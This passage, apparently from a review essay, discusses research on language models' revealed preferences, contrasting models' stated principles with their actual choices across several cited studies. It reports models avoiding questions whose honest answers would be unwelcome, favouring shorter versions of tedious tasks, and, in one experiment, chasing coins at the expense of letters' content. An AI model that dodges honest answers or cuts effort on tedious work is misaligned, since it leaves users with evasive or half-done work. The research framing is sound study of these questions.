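Most of these choices had no consequences for the model. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared the principles that models state with their choices in detailed scenarios. Wang and colleagues object that those scenarios were still hypothetical, because a model that says it would divert a trolley does not have to do so. In their own study, models had to begin the tasks they chose.

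The choices revealed some preferences that developers probably did not intend. Models chose the shorter version more often when a task was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. They avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Nearly all preferred questions that invited the sort of abstract reflection they write when left to themselves to questions people had asked. These choices are firmer evidence than an opinion about a parrot, although it is unclear whether a longer task is any burden to a model.

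In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models choose actions with uncertain results. The preferences they inferred from these choices described the models' later actions substantially better than the models' own statements did. Predictions of what a model will do should therefore draw on its observed choices as well as its statements.

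But behaviour can be ambiguous too. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) let three Claude models trade off coins against the content of letters they could read. Sonnet 3.7 pursued the coins without apparent hesitation. Opus 4 found the same way to collect them, but in several runs it expressed strong conflict, and once it stopped itself from visiting more rooms. A model that pursues the coins may not care about the letters, or it may have assumed that its task was to earn coins.

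Even a consistent preference need not be a goal that the model works towards. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. This links two kinds of answer but doesn't show that a model would act on either. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Zhou and Ackerman, who tried to use models' preferences as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect. The preferences might have been too weak to affect effort, or the models might already have been doing their best, in which case no reward could have improved their work.
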